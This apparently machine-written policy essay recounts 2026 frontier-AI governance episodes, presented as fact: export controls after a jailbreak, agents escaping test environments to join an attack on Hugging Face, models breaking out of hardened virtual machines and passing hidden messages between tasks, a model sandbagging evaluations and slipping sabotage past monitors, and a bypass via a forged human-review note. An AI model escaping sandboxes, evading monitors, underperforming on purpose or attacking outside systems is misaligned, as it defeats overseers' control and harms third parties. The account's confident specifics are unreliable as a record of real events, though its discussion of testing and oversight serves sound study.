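The restraint also lasted only nine weeks. On June 9, Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners, while Fable 5 went on general sale with the company's strongest filters so far. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on those safeguards in the month before launch. So the delay allowed some real safety work and gave other companies time to repair their software.

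### When Washington stepped in

Three days after that launch, the US government imposed export controls on both models. The order barred foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using them, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

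A report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, prompted the controls. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities for them and written code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and CAISI tested the old and new safeguards. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and users regained access the next day.

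This is the only decision in the table that a company took under a binding order, and the finding behind it may have been one of the weakest. Anthropic says it gave the same vulnerability to eight other models, including one from a Chinese lab and its own small Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic has an interest in this account, but CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* also describes the abilities in the Amazon report as nothing new. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* gives a much more alarming account, which would make the order reasonable if it is right: Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that opened up the full cyber abilities of Mythos 5.

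The government had the power to act but no agreed way to decide whether the finding was serious. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each jailbreak on four criteria:

- how far it takes the user beyond what existing tools can do;
- how many kinds of attack it works for;
- how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack;
- how easily other people could find it.

On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon finding would score very low on the first. A company should not be the only judge of such scores, but if both sides had accepted a scale, the argument might have taken two days instead of more than two weeks. The new classifier also hinders defenders because it blocks more harmless requests during routine coding.

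In late June, two White House offices also requested a milder restriction on OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, asking the company to limit it to partners the government had approved. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed but said it did not want this to become the normal way to release models.

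CAISI did more testing, OpenAI sent experts to Washington to answer questions, and the model went on general sale on July 9. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described this as a green light from the administration. A White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted", and pointed to the executive order of June 2, which rules out mandatory licensing. OpenAI could in principle have refused, but the government had just taken a competitor's best models off the market. The testing clearly affected when the model was released, but there is no public sign that it changed the model itself.

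### Astra and OpenAI's own rule

Unlike a government request, OpenAI's policy set out in advance what the company would have to do after a dangerous test result. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and it paused any internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security controls.

The tests were unusually persuasive. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. The answers might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a second version from 20 serious flaws, made public more recently, in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser. Astra did far better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two unreported flaws. Experts then watched it take over a computer through a hardened browser. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed the Critical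 designation, the company's first.

OpenAI had already added the safeguards by then. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for Sol. If each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried ten different jailbreaks would still get at least one answer about 59% of the time (1 − 0.915^10). OpenAI therefore also relies on filters outside the model and on monitoring that can stop a task. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work.

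Two days after the designation, OpenAI released the model to the public. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says Upcoming Model Is So Capable It Requires Stronger Guardrails* (2026), a Reuters story, notes that the threshold had been theoretical until then. Crossing the threshold delayed parts of Astra's development and release by some weeks and made the product safer, but did not come close to stopping either.

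Some of these measures lost OpenAI goodwill among its customers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards can pause or stop legitimate work, even work unrelated to security. A company that cared only about product safety would probably have set them to interrupt people less often. It would still have wanted some of them, because a business that runs an agent on its own computers has good reason to want the agent to stay within its instructions.

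California's law probably had little influence, because its maximum fine of $1 million is too small to explain weeks of delay to a flagship model. OpenAI's own policy, and the attention that followed a hacking incident in July, explain the delay much better.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI discovered that incident on July 20. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that thousands of the company's agents had escaped their test environment and hundreds had joined an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks, starting in late July.

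OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which announced the pause on August 18, cited the incident and the early evidence about Astra as its two reasons for slowing down. The company reached its conclusion about Astra on August 6, after the pause had begun, so the test result cannot have started the pause. It probably helped prolong the slowdown, though. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28, and many jobs involving Astra had to wait for more secure environments.

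The incident also led OpenAI to monitor its models much more widely. It had previously concentrated on internal use and its biggest training runs, and had not monitored every test in which a model could use tools. It now monitors all reinforcement learning and all evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol. Monitoring takes the equivalent of about 20 extra chips for every 100 running the monitored job. A spokesperson said that OpenAI would not pass the cost directly on to customers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

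Under the August rules, staff had to pause a job unless they could establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. When an agent reached an outside chatbot on September 20, the run continued for two and a half hours after the alert because an automatic shutdown failed, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). If the alert was top priority, that was about five times the limit.

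OpenAI stopped its most capable models again, this time until October 1. It then moved training and testing into offline environments and had its strongest models attack the boundaries. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that these models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and ways to pass messages between tasks that were supposed to be separate. Planned testing could have found all three problems before July.

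Product safety probably explains much of both pauses. Outside victims such as Hugging Face could sue, customers were frightened, and the press was paying close attention. Still, stopping work on unreleased models was more than most customers would have asked for, particularly the second time, when the agent had only sent questions to a chatbot.

### Planned tests and incidents

Incidents led to the two general pauses in training, while planned tests mostly led to filters, limits on access and delays to a particular model. One explanation is that incidents are harder to dispute than test results. A company's agents did break into Hugging Face, whereas success on a practice network leaves open whether a model could break into a bank.

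Planned tests also missed some problems. In July OpenAI gave a limited number of staff a model built to work on its own for long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the staff saw new kinds of failure that pre-release evaluations had not caught, so the company suspended access and built new evaluations based on those failures.

OpenAI turned the Hugging Face attack into a test in the same way. It took the hardest tasks from the evaluation its agents had been running and added decoy targets, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its normal safeguards, targeted the decoys in 56% of these tests, while Astra never did.

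Learning from incidents is a good method when the first one is survivable. It worked tolerably well here because the damage was limited and somebody noticed. But if a model could help a beginner start a pandemic, companies would need to know before it happened, so for that kind of harm they have to rely almost entirely on planned tests.

### Fixes after government testing

The best-documented effect of outside testing is that companies fix the flaws it finds. In July 2025 CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, and found two security flaws. The testers first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but when they combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent, they could take control of the computer it was using and impersonate the user on websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business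 day, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

OpenAI fixed the flaws impressively fast, but this case is close to pure product safety. The flaws put paying customers at risk, and OpenAI would have fixed them just as fast if a hobbyist had reported them. CAISI helped by finding them first, which matters if a criminal would otherwise have done so.

AISI's work on biological misuse is stronger evidence for the governance route. From May 2025 it attacked the safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, using prototypes of the filters, versions of the models without their usual refusals, and the written reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitors. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards after each round of attacks, and AISI then attacked again. AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports, some of which led to engineering fixes, changes in how OpenAI enforced its rules, or further training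 of the classifiers. By the end, AISI thought that the safeguards were substantially stronger and that an attacker developing a universal jailbreak would have set off enough warnings to get banned.

Government testers got past Anthropic's classifiers too, by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed the request, and the company patched the weakness. They also built a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful conversations. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that this jailbreak led the company to restructure its safeguards instead of blocking only that one method.

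Few customers would notice whether a determined attacker could get past a filter on pathogens, so concern for product safety alone would probably have left more of these holes open. But the testers improved filters that the companies had already decided to have, and neither body could have forced a company to adopt one it did not want.

### Worrying results that changed little

In November 2024 AISI published a test of an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released the month before. In most cases the testers defeated its safeguards with jailbreaks that anyone could find online, according to Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*. Anthropic kept the model on sale. It did not yet consider its models dangerous enough to need stronger protection, so its policy did not require it to act on a broken safeguard. Anthropic introduced the ASL-3 filters six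 months later. The test result may have helped to shape them, but their timing depended on the danger threshold in Anthropic's policy.

OpenAI's release of Astra is more troubling. The company's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, reports that the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected when testers pushed it to evade the monitors, and could sometimes get sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors when told to try. OpenAI justified the release on the grounds that these conditions were artificial and that Astra broke fewer rules than Sol overall. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

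That decision may have been defensible, but it relied heavily on alignment tests, and other tests gave contrary evidence. AISI found more unsanctioned attacks by Astra than by earlier OpenAI models in its simulations, while OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date. Both findings can be true because they come from different tests. AISI published its result on September 28, 25 days after the release. There is no public sign that it changed how OpenAI sold the model, and a result published after launch is much less likely to change anything.

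There were also warnings before the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI concedes in its technical report on the incident that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but nobody had decided in advance which signals should stop a run.

In August, after disclosing its first three break-ins, Anthropic announced changes to its security and alignment work, but no pause like OpenAI's. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that month that Anthropic believed its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one. Anthropic's incidents were smaller than the attack on Hugging Face, so the difference may be reasonable. But the two companies had no common rule for how bad an incident must be before training stops, and each judged its own case.

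### What the public record leaves out

Nearly all the evidence that testing works comes from the companies that acted on the results. OpenAI and Anthropic both published accounts of government testing on September 12, 2025, and both describe problems they fixed. OpenAI says what "some" of AISI's reports led to, but not whether any led to no change. A lab that ignored an alarming result would have little reason to write about it, and so would a tester that depends on the lab's goodwill.

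Medicine gives an idea of how large this kind of bias can be. In 2008, Turner and colleagues compared the US regulator's records of 74 registered antidepressant trials with the versions published in journals. The regulator judged 38 of the 74 trials (51%) positive, but 94% of the published trials looked positive, because drug companies had left many disappointing trials unpublished and made others look more positive. Nobody has an equivalent of the regulator's records for AI evaluations, so the share of worrying results that changed a decision is unknown.

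The public record also understates the effect of testing in some ways. A lab may quietly drop a dangerous feature because it expects AISI to find it, or delay a model without explaining why, and outsiders would not count either as an effect of testing. Incidents with outside victims are also harder to hide than bad test results, so the record probably exaggerates how much incidents matter compared with tests.

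Companies also choose how to explain their decisions. A lab that slows down because it fears a lawsuit or an export ban would rather credit its own caution, and a government may describe an order as voluntary cooperation. In the dispute over whether the US government had approved GPT-5.6, for example, even the people involved disagreed about whose decision it was.

A public register of evaluations could supply much of the missing evidence fairly cheaply. Before testing a frontier model, testers would record its name, the danger they were testing for and the result that would worry them. The lab would later add what it changed in response, even if it changed nothing. Sensitive details could stay confidential, as long as every registered test eventually had an entry for its outcome. Within a year or two, researchers could compare worrying results that led to a change with those that did not.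 They could also check whether it mattered that the test came before the launch, or that someone outside the lab had the power to delay the launch.
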